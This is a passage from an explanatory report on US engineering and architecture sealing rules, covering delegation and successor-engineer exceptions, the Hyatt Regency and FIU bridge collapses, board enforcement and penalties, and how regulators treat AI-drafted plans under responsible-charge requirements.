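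Under New York's rules on delegating parts of a design, a second licensee's certification can reduce the checking that the first professional has to do. According to the New York State Education Department's *Practice* guideline, a lead designer may leave secondary components, such as stairs or roof trusses, to a designer working for the contractor. The lead designer must set out in writing all the requirements for the component, then confirm in writing that the result meets them and fits the building. The lead designer does not have to redo the truss calculations, because another New York licensee must sign and certify them. When an unlicensed owner has drawn the plans, no licensee has certified them, so the reviewer must evaluate all of the work.

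### Taking over another engineer's design

Florida relies much less on the original engineer. A successor engineer there reuses documents that another engineer has already sealed, perhaps because the original engineer has left the project. Under the Florida Statutes' *Seals* (2024), the successor must be able to "independently re-create" all of the original engineer's work. By sealing it, the successor becomes fully responsible, and the original engineer is no longer liable for the work taken over.

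The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer* (2025) requires an engineer who takes over another engineer's work to document calculations, site visits and research, and to be able to produce the records on demand. The drawings can stay as they are, but the records must show that the successor has "rethought and reworked the entire design process". The successor must also replace the first engineer's title block and seal with their own, and notify that engineer before sealing anything. The notice gives the first engineer a chance to object or mention a problem, though the rule does not require a reply.

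The statute's wording is a little softer than the rule Florida used from 1988 to 2018. The old rule, in the Florida Administrative Code, required evidence that the successor had "in fact recreated" all the work, while the statute requires only the ability to do so. The current rule still requires records of the reworking, which limits the difference, because an engineer who merely felt capable of repeating the calculations would not have those records.

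In the beam example, the successor could keep the drawing but would have to work out the loads again, and so would have a fair chance of learning about the archive. Florida's rule addresses the main weakness of late review by making the reviewer redo the design. The rule doesn't require this for supporting documents such as soil reports and legal surveys, which an engineer may rely on without becoming their successor.

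The ABA Forum on Construction Law's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018) describes a similar rule for engineers in Alabama. It applied when the original engineer had become unavailable, when a standard design was adapted to a new site, and when plans carried an out-of-state seal. The successor had to repeat all the professional services, though not the drafting, and build a complete design file with the design criteria, calculations and code research. The successor also bore the burden of showing compliance.

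### The exceptions compared

| Rule | Who prepared the original | What the sealer must do | What record must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, work by others | Anyone outside the sealer's direct supervision, unless it was unauthorised practice | Thoroughly review the work and bring it up to standard | Written evaluation, dated, signed, sealed and kept for six years |
| Utah, thorough review | An engineer or architect licensed in any state, or a person exempt from licensure | Thoroughly review the work and make corrections | None named in the statute |
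| Wisconsin, plans by others | A professional with credentials in some state, whose seal is on the plans | Review for code compliance and take responsibility for supervising construction | Signed and sealed certificate, attached to the filed plans |
| NCARB, prototypical buildings | An architect licensed in any American jurisdiction | Review the documents and modify them to meet local requirements | Records of the review and of how the architect used the work |
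| NCARB, work that need not be by an architect | Manufacturers, suppliers, contractors, consultants and others | Review the work and have reason to trust it | None named in the rule |
| Florida, successor engineer | An engineer who has already sealed it | Rework the whole design, though not the drawings, and notify the first engineer | Calculations, site visits and research, available on demand |

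### When the first author is a machine

None of these exceptions mentions software, and boards are still deciding how to treat it. Minutes in the Texas Board of Architectural Examiners' *Board Meeting Agenda* (2026) show that in February 2026 the board discussed AI and the duty to seal drawings, and agreed to list the use of technology, including AI, as an emerging issue in its strategic plan. If a board regards an AI system as the engineer's own tool, the drawings it produces are the engineer's and need no exception. The exceptions matter if the board regards the output as someone else's work, or if a client brings plans that an AI system has already drawn.

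Wisconsin's rule would then be of no use, because a machine has no credential and cannot seal the original. A professional in another state could seal the machine's plans first, and a Wisconsin professional could then certify them. But this would help only if the first professional had properly earned the right to seal them. Otherwise two people would have approved the plans, each relying partly on the other's licence.

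The allowance for prototypical buildings does not cover AI output for the same reason, since an architect must have prepared the documents. West Virginia's definition also requires that the owner has already built the design in more than one place. Existing buildings are useful evidence because some mistakes will have shown up in them. If an AI system draws a new layout for each site, there is no such evidence, even if all its layouts look alike.

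Whether Utah's rule covers AI-drawn plans depends on who used the AI system. Software is not a "person exempt from licensure" in any ordinary sense, but someone who may lawfully design a small building without a licence could have an AI system draw it. An engineer could then argue that this person prepared the plans, much as if they had used a drafting program. The argument is weaker if the person wrote a two-sentence prompt and cannot explain anything in the drawings. If the argument succeeds, Utah's statute would let the engineer seal plans that no qualified human had designed, after a thorough review but with no written record.

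New York's rule fits AI work better because its wording does not require the first author to be licensed. An owner who uses an AI system to draw plans for their own building closely resembles the owner in the guideline who drew them by hand, and a house plan from an AI website resembles one bought by mail. A company that uses AI to design buildings for particular New York clients more closely resembles the unlicensed firm that an engineer should report. In the permitted cases, the engineer would have to record the "source of the documents". An investigator would learn little from the software's name without its version and the instructions it received, and the rule does not expressly require the engineer to record either.

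The architects' allowance for work that an architect need not prepare could cover some machine output, such as a list of door sizes. The difficulty is deciding when an architect can "reasonably trust" that output. An architect who has checked hundreds of lists from the same program against the drawings has grounds for trusting the next one, at least until the program changes. That trust would not extend to the building's structural design, which usually falls outside the allowance anyway.

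Florida's rule does not apply to AI-drafted work, because an AI system is not an engineer whose seal is on the documents. Yet its standard of review would suit such work best, because it hardly depends on the first author's competence. The successor engineer has to work out the design again and keep proof of having done so. This takes time. An engineer who applied the standard to forty AI-drafted plan sets could keep all the drawings, but would still have to redo forty sets of calculations and visit the sites.

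## How boards and courts have enforced the sealing rules

Thomas Reilly's case in New York was easy to prove because the evaluations the rule required were not in the file. Cases are harder for boards to prove when the paperwork looks complete or the dispute is about how closely an engineer supervised or examined the work. Missouri's courts have decided two such cases, with opposite results, and federal investigators examined a similar failure after a bridge collapsed in Florida.

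### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City collapsed into the lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Missouri's licensing board later revoked the licences of two structural engineers, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan, and their firm's certificate to practise. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld all three revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

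Gillum was the firm's president, and his seal was on the structural drawings. Duncan, the project engineer, worked under Gillum's direct supervision. They had designed the fourth-floor walkway to hang directly above the second-floor one. Six steel rods would run from the atrium roof down through both walkways, and each walkway would rest on the rods separately. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods instead. One set would hold up the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

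Suppose each walkway puts a load W on each of its connections to the rods. Near the roof, a rod carries 2W in either design. In the original design, the fourth-floor connection, where the rod holds up a steel beam, carries only W, from its own walkway. In the revised design, the lower walkway also hangs from that beam, so the connection carries 2W. The National Bureau of Standards investigated the collapse and found that even the original connection had only 60 percent of the capacity that the building code required, and the one actually built had 31 percent. If one connection failed, the whole walkway would fall, because nothing else could take over the load.

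Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. But the drawings he sent looked as though the engineers had already designed them, and they left out load figures that Havens would have needed. Havens therefore assumed the engineers had done the calculations when it prepared its shop drawings, the detailed drawings a fabricator works from, but nobody had done them.

The engineers could still have caught this when Havens sent them the shop drawings for approval. A technician at their firm compared the sizes and materials with the design drawings, and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the critical change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He did not work out what the assembled connection would look like, although this was standard practice and the firm's own procedures called for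 a detailed check. The technician had no power to refuse the drawings, and Duncan and Gillum approved them without examining the connection.

The engineers had one more opportunity to check the walkways. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, the owner paid them an additional fee to check the design of the entire atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The engineers reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but they had checked only the steel in the roof.

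### Why the engineers could not delegate the duty

The engineers' main defence was that structural engineers commonly let fabricators design steel connections, so relying on Havens was not negligent. The court held that evidence of custom was irrelevant. Under Missouri's statute, an engineer who seals any of the plans is responsible for the whole engineering project unless he or she attaches a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, which Gillum had not done. The duty was non-delegable, meaning an engineer may have other people do the work but is still responsible for whether they do it properly.

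Gillum objected that he could not accept responsibility for the fabricator's employees because he had no authority over them. This is a reasonable objection, since responsibility is usually justified by control. But Gillum could reject Havens's drawings even though he did not control how Havens prepared them, and his firm's contract required it to review them. The court also pointed out that the law exempted fabricators' employees from licensing. If engineers could pass responsibility to them, no licensed person would be responsible for the connections.

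The same principle applied within the firm. Duncan was responsible for the connections and could not excuse himself by blaming Havens. Gillum was responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own, which included sealing a structural drawing without reviewing it or making sure someone else had. That finding does not prevent the head of a firm from relying on a colleague's check, provided the check takes place.

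The ruling on custom partly addresses the worry that the standard of care could fall if most of the profession became careless. A Missouri engineer whose statutory duty is clear can't escape discipline by showing that colleagues neglect it too. But the ruling depends on the wording of a statute, and a court hearing an ordinary negligence claim may give custom more weight.

The court also upheld a definition of gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", and said the engineers would have been subject to discipline even if the walkways had not collapsed. In practice, the collapse led investigators to the design. A third walkway in the same atrium never fell, although it had a high probability of failing during the life of the building. The board added charges about that walkway during the hearing on the other two.

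### An engineer who reviewed the work late

In 2001 a builder, Landmark, hired an architect to design a warehouse and office in Independence, Missouri. The architect made changes the city wanted but billed Landmark another $17,000 and refused to seal the plans until it paid. Landmark instead hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to finish the job. Bird reviewed the architect's plans, added structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure, moved a doorway and sealed every page. Nobody claimed that the plans were substandard, but the licensing board suspended Bird's licence for three years, followed by a year of probation, because Bird had not supervised the architect.

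In *Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008), the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously reversed the decision against Bird, an engineer. The statute required engineers to seal documents they had "prepared" or that others had prepared under their immediate personal supervision. The board had concentrated on supervision, but the court held that Bird had prepared the plans himself. It reasoned that preparing a document does not require drafting it from scratch, since otherwise an engineer could not use a detail from a standard text or an earlier set of drawings. The court found it sufficient that Bird had thoroughly reviewed and modified the architect's work and accepted responsibility for all of it.

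The court added that the supervision requirement was meant for unlicensed staff, and that it made no sense to require Bird to supervise another licensed professional with whom he had no working relationship. It distinguished the Hyatt case because Duncan and Gillum had failed to check drawings they were responsible for, whereas Bird had checked the drawings in his case.

Alabama's rule for architects would exclude a reviewer like Bird, who came to the work late but reviewed it carefully. The Missouri court took a more sensible view of Bird's conduct, but its two arguments do not fit together well. If a thorough review and some changes count as preparing a document, it is hard to see why they should not count when an unlicensed person produced the first draft. Yet the court said that an engineer may not seal an unlicensed subordinate's work without having directly supervised it. An engineer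 who reviewed and corrected plans drawn by software could cite the court's reasoning on preparation, and a board could cite its reasoning on supervision in reply.

The case is also weak evidence about how courts judge the quality of a review. The commission that heard the facts had accepted that Bird's review was thorough, and the Supreme Court noted that nothing in the record suggested he had failed to check and recalculate the architect's work, so the court never had to decide how much checking was enough. A more demanding Missouri rule took effect in June 2003, too late to apply to Bird. Like Alabama's rule for successor engineers, it requires a complete design file and puts the burden of showing compliance on the engineer who takes over.

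Bird spent five years defending plans that nobody had called unsafe. The case began when the architect complained to the board, and the court regarded the complaint as part of the fee dispute. The architect had also sued Landmark for the extra money but lost, and Landmark won back the $15,906 it had already paid. When the board was deciding Bird's penalty, the state's lawyer urged substantial discipline, saying the affair had ruined the architect's career. The court replied that licensing exists to protect the public, not licensees.

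### The peer review of the Florida bridge

On March 15, 2018, a partly built pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell onto a road in Miami, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. FIGG Bridge Engineers had designed the 174-foot concrete span, which was unusual enough that the Florida Department of Transportation required a peer review by a firm with no other part in the project. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes its investigation in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

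The state's manual required the reviewer to verify the design using different programs and processes from those of the engineer of record, who had sealed the design and was responsible for it. This made the check independent of the reasoning and the tool that produced the work. The reviewer had to confirm the design assumptions and results, compliance with state and federal requirements, and the accuracy and completeness of the plans. The applicable standards also required an analysis of the bridge during the different phases of construction.

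The bridge fell during construction when it failed at a node, a joint where its members meet. Louis Berger, the firm that did the review, had built its own computer model of the bridge. The model treated the bridge as a single, finished structure and calculated the forces within its members, but it did not cover the nodes or the stages of construction.

Money and time explain much of the omission. FIGG had planned for another of its own offices to do the review, and had not budgeted for an outside firm. Louis Berger first offered to do it for $110,000 in ten weeks, while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks. Its engineer later told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the agreement with FIGG did not allow enough time or money for it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed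 the scope of work in the contract.

Louis Berger's review engineer nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans "have been verified by independent review" and met the requirements. The state was partly at fault for the missing node checks, because its manual did not specifically require checking the forces at all the nodes. The NTSB concluded that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse. But the review also left out the construction stages, which it was required to cover.

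The state's checks on the reviewer were weak too. In 2013 the department had refused to approve Louis Berger for this kind of complex bridge work because its engineers had not shown enough relevant experience. The department's website later listed the firm as qualified by mistake. FIGG relied on the listing and did not ask for the qualification letter, and the department did not check its own records. The department also accepted the nearly complete plans for the span without the peer review documents. It requested those documents in November 2017 and received them the same day.

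The probable-cause statement in the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* attributes the collapse to FIGG's calculation errors and lists the inadequate peer review as a contributing cause. Equipment World's *NTSB* carried a statement disputing this, citing full-scale tests by the consultants WJE. WJE concluded that the fundamental cause was the builder's failure to roughen a concrete surface at the joint. If WJE is right, even an excellent review of the design might not have prevented the collapse, but the reviewer would still have certified a check it had not completed.

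### Changes that nobody treated as changes

By the time the span was on its permanent supports, some cracks in the concrete at the joint were more than 40 times wider than engineers generally accept. FIGG's engineers told the other parties several times that there was no safety concern. They decided to tighten steel rods inside a diagonal member that met the deck at the cracked joint. The diagonal sloped at only about 32 degrees, so tightening the rods added about 1.6 times as much force pushing the joint sideways as clamping it together. The bridge fell just after workers finished tightening the rods.

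FIGG's engineer of record told investigators that this work was not a design change, because it returned the bridge to its "pre-existing condition". So nobody sent it for peer review. The NTSB disagreed because the cracks had grown and the bridge now rested on different supports. It concluded that an independent engineer should have reviewed the plan and a professional engineer should have signed and sealed it.

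Duncan had made a similar mistake about the second set of rods at the Hyatt. In both cases, the engineer in charge regarded a late change as essentially the same design, so it did not get the examination a new design would have had. A seal is supposed to apply to one exact version of a document, but that does not help much when the people making a change don't think of it as a new version.

### What followed for the people involved

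In June 2022 the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (2022) accepted W. Denney Pate's voluntary surrender of his licence and his waiver of the right to reapply in Florida. ENR's *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment* identifies Pate as FIGG's engineer in charge of the bridge. The surrender came more than four years after the collapse. The board's entry contains no finding about what Pate did wrong, so other engineers can learn very little from it.

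In 2021 the federal government also barred FIGG from federally funded projects until 2029 (WFSU, 2024). Victims and their families sued the companies that designed and built the bridge. ENR's *How Berger's Peer Review Role Figures In Potential Bridge Collapse Settlement* reported in 2019 that Louis Berger, the peer reviewer, was the only defendant that had not agreed to terms. A peer reviewer can therefore face a lawsuit over its review even when another firm produced the design.

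### Ordinary cases

Most disciplinary cases involve no collapse and attract little attention. The Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Notice Regarding Plan Stamping* (2025) lists plan stamping as misconduct, alongside fraud and gross negligence. *A Tough Lesson*, from PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, describes a Kentucky engineer who sealed a plan by a drafting technician outside the engineer's control. The engineer first heard of the project when someone asked for the seal. The penalty was a $5,000 fine and a 60-hour ethics course.

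That case was unusually clear because an engineer who first hears of a project when it is finished cannot have supervised it. If the engineer had attended one early meeting, the board would have had to argue about whether that was enough supervision.

Other recent cases involve people who used a seal or a professional's name without authority. One, brought by the State of Oklahoma against an engineering firm, went to a hearing in January 2026. A civil engineer who had left the firm in 2023 told the board that he had neither prepared nor authorised the plans. The firm did not respond to a subpoena. The board concluded that engineering services had been offered or performed without a current licence, and that clients and permitting authorities had been misled about who was in charge of the plans.

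In Florida, the state board accused an engineer's son of forging his father's signature hundreds of times, mostly on inspection reports, according to ENR's *Florida Board*. A contractor or agency had noticed irregularities in the reports and complained about the father, who the board then discovered had died in 2018. The allegations involve forgery and unlicensed practice rather than plan stamping, but they show how little the people who receive a seal may check it, even to confirm that the engineer is alive, which is much easier than confirming that he or she supervised a design.

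### What boards can see

The Hyatt and Florida bridge cases followed collapses. A rival's complaint started the case against Bird, and a complaint about odd paperwork exposed the forged inspections. A board that waits for a collapse or a complaint will see only some of the offences. When an engineer seals a sound set of plans without reading them, the client gets a permit quickly and has no reason to object. The engineer won't report it, a drafter who knows may be afraid of losing work, and the people who will use the building don't know it happened.

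Complainants may also have their own interests. In Florida, complaints about engineers' reports on property damage rose from one in 2021 to at least nine in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Board Drafting Rules That Could Stem Bogus Engineering Reports in Claims* (2026). The disputed reports supported homeowners' claims against insurers, and one frequent complainant was an engineer who wrote reports for insurers. Careless reports are therefore more likely to reach the board when someone stands to lose money from them. The complaints may still be valid, and some alleged that engineers had looked only at photographs.

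One engineer claimed to have written as many as 300 of these reports in a year. With about 250 working days, that is more than one a day, each supposedly based on an investigation of a damaged building. This rate suggests that the engineer took on more work than one person could plausibly examine properly in the time available, though it doesn't prove that any particular report is bad. Building departments could similarly count how many plans each professional seals, without waiting for a complaint.

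Florida's board struggled to act on complaints because its rules mostly covered the design of new projects. Its prosecutor said that it was difficult to find probable cause without rules for damage reports. By January 2026 the board was drafting rules that would require engineers to explain how the damage occurred, document the weather event and verify information that other people had recorded for them on site. Engineers could change their methods several times before such a rule is adopted. The board's lawyer said that adoption takes at least about 100 days, usually closer to six months, and occasionally almost two years.

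As in Reilly's case, boards find it easier to enforce requirements that leave a clear record. The Maryland Board of Professional Engineers' *Disciplinary Actions* includes cases of two offences that an official can establish from a database. In 2019 the board issued several orders against engineers who had not met continuing education requirements, and in 2022 it imposed a $1,000 fine for sealing work with a lapsed licence.

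Boards have disciplined people for sealing unsupervised work. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Texas* classified 31 recent disciplinary cases in the state and put eight of them, or 26 percent, in this category, more than in any other. But a count of cases can't show whether discipline deters the offence, because the board could be catching nearly everyone who commits it or very few. To measure deterrence, a board would need to examine a random sample of sealed work, estimate how often engineers had sealed without proper supervision, and see whether that rate fell after enforcement became stricter.

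### Whether the penalties are large enough

Fines are generally small. The Kentucky engineer's $5,000 fine was high compared with some other cases. In the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Zeyn B. Uzman, PE*, an engineer who sealed negligent drawings for two timber footbridges paid a $2,000 fine and $2,634 in costs, and received a reprimand and two years' probation. The same board's *David Chavez* records a $5,000 fine in 2025 for an unlicensed person who sealed documents under someone else's name and licence number. According to PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Practice*, New York cases that included approving work without proper supervision often ended in probation, monitoring and fines, with suspensions for more serious conduct.

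A fine can be a weak deterrent. Suppose the engineer with forty plan sets studies five and seals the other thirty-five unread. If each set takes eight hours to review and the engineer's time is worth $150 an hour, skipping the reviews saves $42,000. If the chance of getting caught is one in a hundred, a $5,000 fine adds only $50 to the expected cost. Losing a licence that would have earned $100,000 a year for another ten years adds $10,000, which is still less than the saving. These numbers are invented, and a lawsuit after an injury could cost much more than either penalty. But under these assumptions, raising the chance of detection would deter more than doubling the fine would.

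The Supreme Court of Missouri assumed in Bird's case that personal liability gives engineers an "extra incentive" to guarantee their work. That is plausible when an engineer expects bad work to come to light, but less so when most of the work is sound anyway, because the engineer may seal unread plans for years without consequences.

Florida has a more promising method, although it uses it on engineers already facing discipline. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order Adopting Settlement Stipulation* (2026) concerns an engineer who sealed plans in October 2023 to replace the fire alarm system in a twelve-storey condominium. According to the board's complaint, the plans did not show how the system would control smoke, release magnetic door locks or monitor the fire pump. These were omissions, like the archive above the floor beam, and omissions are easy to miss in finished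 drawings.

The engineer settled the case in February 2026 for a $1,000 fine and $1,557.95 in costs. He may not practise fire protection engineering until he passes the national examination in that field. After that, he must give the board, six and eighteen months after the order, lists of all the fire alarm designs he has sealed. The board's consultant will choose two projects from each list and examine the plans and calculations at the engineer's expense. An unfavourable report can lead to further discipline.

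Because the consultant chooses the projects, the engineer can't prepare a few especially good ones for inspection. The review can also catch dangerous omissions before a fire occurs. It won't necessarily show how carefully the engineer checked the work, since plans can be sound by luck or because a subordinate was competent. It also covers only engineers the board has already disciplined, so it misses those who seal unread plans but have never been the subject of a complaint.

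## Whether AI is a tool, a subordinate or an outside author

In the cases boards and courts have decided, people prepared the disputed work. When an AI system prepares it, a board must first decide which of its rules apply. The board could treat the system as a tool the engineer used, a subordinate the engineer supervised, or an outside author whose finished work the engineer took over.

Suppose an AI system, rather than a junior engineer, designed the beam under the archive. The system used a load of 50 pounds per square foot because the floor plan labelled the room "office". A senior engineer first sees the calculation when it is complete, spends a day checking it and wants to seal it.

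If the system is a tool, the calculation is the senior's own work, and checking it at the end is a normal way to use a program. Since 1993, the Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* has made engineers "responsible for the results generated by any computer software and hardware" they use in their services. The rule makes clear who is responsible for a bad beam, but not how much checking the senior must do.

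If the AI system is a subordinate, the day spent checking its finished work comes too late. The senior engineer should have directed the work as the system did it, and approved the load before the system chose a beam. In Florida, the senior engineer would also need personal knowledge of the subordinate's technical abilities. An engineer can learn a junior's strengths over several years, but what they know about an AI system may be out of date as soon as the vendor changes the model.

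If the system is an outside author, the senior needs one of the exceptions for finished work, which in New York could mean a written evaluation. A board that borrowed Florida's standard for successor engineers would require the senior to rework the design. Florida is even stricter with architects. The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for a Successor Architect Adopting as His Own the Work* requires architects who reuse another's sealed documents to be able to prove that they "in fact recreated all the work".

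The same day of checking could therefore be enough or not, depending on what the board calls the software.

### The groundwater case

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered this problem in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. A client had hired Engineer A, an environmental engineer, to write a report and prepare a set of plans and specifications. The report was about an organic compound that was causing concern as a contaminant, and included an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The plans and specifications were for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at that site.

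Engineer A had strong technical skills but was less confident about writing, and had relied on a supervisor to review drafts. The supervisor had recently retired. Engineer A had no experience with the AI software they turned to, which was new to the market.

For the report, Engineer A gave the software the client's information and got a first draft after a few rounds of prompting. Engineer A then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched online for copied phrases and made small changes to the wording. The report went to the client marked as a draft, but with Engineer A's seal on it.

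Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features required by local regulations. The client was satisfied with the report, apart from minor edits, but remarked that it read as if two different authors had written it.

The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but had not asked the client's permission to share private information with the software and had not included the necessary technical citations.
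2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans and giving them to the client.
3. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The finding on privacy depends on where the software ran, which the board did not explore. The board considered uploading the client's information to an "open-source" interface equivalent to making it public. But "open-source" means that anyone may inspect and use the software's code, and a copy running on Engineer A's own computer could have processed the information without sending it anywhere.

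### A tool in one paragraph and an intern in the next

The board asked whether AI was a new tool for engineers or "something more", and never quite answered. It compared Engineer A's checking of the report to the review an intern's draft would get. It also compared using AI for the plans to directing an intern, and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results. Yet the board called the AI a tool in its second conclusion and compared it to other design software in its third.

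This makes the advice on disclosure hard to follow. In its discussion, the board reasoned that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work. That makes sense if AI is like an intern or a co-author, since people don't credit tools such as spreadsheets. But the board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to disclose, which makes more sense if AI is a tool.

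The board also left it unclear whether careful checking at the end is enough. It quoted NSPE's position that reviewing finished documents without taking part in their development is not responsible charge. But it accepted that the report was under Engineer A's direction and control because the review was thorough. Engineer A had worked on the report in much the same way as on the plans, by supplying information and then examining what the software produced. It is hard to tell whether the board would have approved if Engineer A had spent a week on the plans and added the missing safety features.

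It may be reasonable to treat the two documents differently, because a reader can check most factual claims in a report against other sources, while plans contain many choices whose reasons are not shown. The board did not make this argument.

The board relied on two of its earlier cases. One of them, Case 90-6, concerned computer-assisted drafting and design, and in its introduction the board already named AI as the next step. The board regarded plain computer drafting as just a better way to draw, but worried that engineers might use design software as "a crutch or substitute for judgement". It still allowed engineers to seal documents that they, or other engineers under their direction and control, had prepared with such a system. This precedent supports the tool view, but the board assumed that an engineer operated the software and made the design choices.

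In Case 98-3, an engineer ordered a CD-ROM advertised with the claim that someone who had never designed a highway could simply point to the "Highways" window and click. The engineer then began offering design and construction services for facilities, with no experience of that work or of the software. The board found this unethical because the engineer was not competent in the field, and added that technology must never replace engineering judgement.

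AI can now draw permit-quality plans for simple buildings, which makes the advertisement's promise much less absurd than it was in the 1990s and the competence rule more important. But the rule would not have prevented the trouble with the groundwater plans. The board accepted that Engineer A was competent, so Engineer A could probably have found the missing safety features by checking the plans properly.

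### What regulators have told licensees

Most American guidance calls AI a tool. NCARB's board of directors adopted a statement on AI in 2024, after 150 members of licensing boards discussed it at a workshop that June. Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (2024) reports that the participants disagreed about how regulators should respond to AI. They nearly agreed on several points, including that regulators should not limit technology that helps architects improve public health, safety and welfare, and that any rule about AI must keep the architect in responsible control and accountable for everything under their seal. NCARB added that evaluating particular AI tools was outside its expertise.

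But NCARB also planned to reassess whether its definition of responsible control "appropriately" covers AI, and to consider whether and when architects should declare its use. Its three resolutions for 2026, listed in a California Architects Board agenda (2026), concern an agreement with a foreign registration board, a restatement of policies, and access to the NCARB certificate. None of their titles suggests a change to that definition.

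Position Statement 6.10, which NCEES adopted in August 2025, describes AI as a tool "to assist, not replace, professional judgment" (*Manual of Policy and Position Statements*, 2025). But it sets more conditions than Florida's software rule does. Licensees must independently check AI output before using it, and the results should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data sources and assumptions behind them.

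NCEES does not define an independent check. If the senior engineer asks the same AI system to check its own beam calculation, it may well accept the 50-pound allowance again. A second program given the same floor plan could make the same mistake. A check that starts from what the client plans to keep in the room is much more likely to catch the mistake.

The statement also urges member boards to write their own guidelines or rules on AI. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to licensees in January 2026, reporting a "noticeable increase" nationally in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. The statement is not law in Idaho, so an engineer there would not break a rule merely by ignoring it. A board might still try to use it as evidence of what a competent engineer would do.

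More recent guidance has not settled the matter. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *61G15, F.A.C* (2026), which compiles the state's engineering rules as of July 6, 2026, still lists the 1993 software rule and has no rule with AI in its title. In Canada, PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, issued its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May, with examples of appropriate and inappropriate use.

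Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, warned in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators should expect inconsistent guidance for now. Cornett considers AI a tool and suggests using it first for administrative work, such as scheduling and summaries, before using it for anything that needs a seal. The article sums up its advice as "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". That may be realistic, but it sets a lower standard for AI, because a person can monitor work without having directed it.

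### Reproducing the work without AI

The North Carolina engineering board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, approved on July 16, 2025, require a licensee who uses AI to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The requirement applies whether AI only assisted or produced the final product.

The guidelines also apply the state's rule on responsible charge to AI, so the licensee should supervise the work in progress and review the final product. Licensees may give an AI system only data they have verified as accurate and complete. They should keep records of the inputs and outputs, how the system processed the data, their assessment of the AI tool and how they validated the results. The guidelines therefore treat AI much like a subordinate, but with a requirement that resembles Florida's rule for engineers who take over someone else's design.

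An ordinary engineering calculation shows what the reproduction requirement can sensibly mean. Finite-element analysis is a way to work out how a structure responds to loads by dividing it into many small pieces. The program writes equations relating the forces on each piece to how far its corners move, and combines them into one system:

Ku = f

Here f lists the loads, K describes the stiffness of the structure, and u lists the unknown movements. Once the program has solved for u, it can calculate the stresses.

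Nobody does this by hand for a large structure. Suppose a model has 30,000 unknown movements, and the non-zero entries in K all lie within 300 places of its diagonal. A standard method of solving the equations takes roughly 30,000 × 300², or 2.7 billion, arithmetic steps. An engineer who completed one step every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,750 years.

Engineers seal designs based on such analyses anyway, and North Carolina's guidelines don't prohibit it. The licensee must be able to reproduce the output without AI, but may still use a computer. If an AI assistant set up the model, the engineer could rebuild it in an ordinary finite-element program. This might take a day or two for a modest structure, and it could reveal errors such as a misplaced support.

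Engineers usually rely on quicker checks. They can compare part of the result with a simple formula, or divide the structure into smaller pieces and see whether the answer changes much. They can also check that the total upward force from the supports equals the total load. In the original calculation, the archive beam carries 1,100 pounds per foot over 30 feet, so its supports should provide 33,000 pounds in total, and a program result of 40,000 would indicate an error.

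The beam would pass this check because both sides of the comparison leave out the archive load. An engineer who had used the client's description to work out the load independently would expect 63,000 pounds and notice the difference. The quick checks are good at finding calculation errors, but the engineer still has to choose the right loads. Once the loads, supports, materials and method are fixed, the equations normally have one right answer, and a different program should give nearly the same one.

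The case is different when an engineer asks an AI agent for a whole design, such as a four-storey office building. Suppose the agent works for several hours without further instructions and makes perhaps 400 choices that matter, including the column spacing, the type of floor, how the frame resists wind, the loads, and the beams and connections.

The engineer could not reproduce this output the way they could reproduce a calculation. Many designs for the building would be acceptable, and two good engineers given the same instructions would almost certainly produce different ones. The agent might also produce a different one if the engineer ran it again.

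North Carolina's requirement might mean only that the engineer could have designed an adequate building without AI. This would exclude the buyer of the highway CD-ROM, but it would add little to the existing rule against working outside one's competence. The requirement might instead mean that the engineer could reconstruct the reasons for each of the agent's choices and show that they were sound, which would be much more useful. Doing this for every choice would take 40 hours at six minutes each.

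The guidelines require the engineer to be able to reproduce the output, but not to actually reproduce it, so an expert could meet that requirement and still seal a design unread. Engineer A could probably have drawn the groundwater plans without AI, but the plans still lacked the safety features. The guidelines' requirements for involvement during the work and for detailed records are more likely to catch this kind of mistake, provided someone looks at the records.

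### The case for keeping the existing rules

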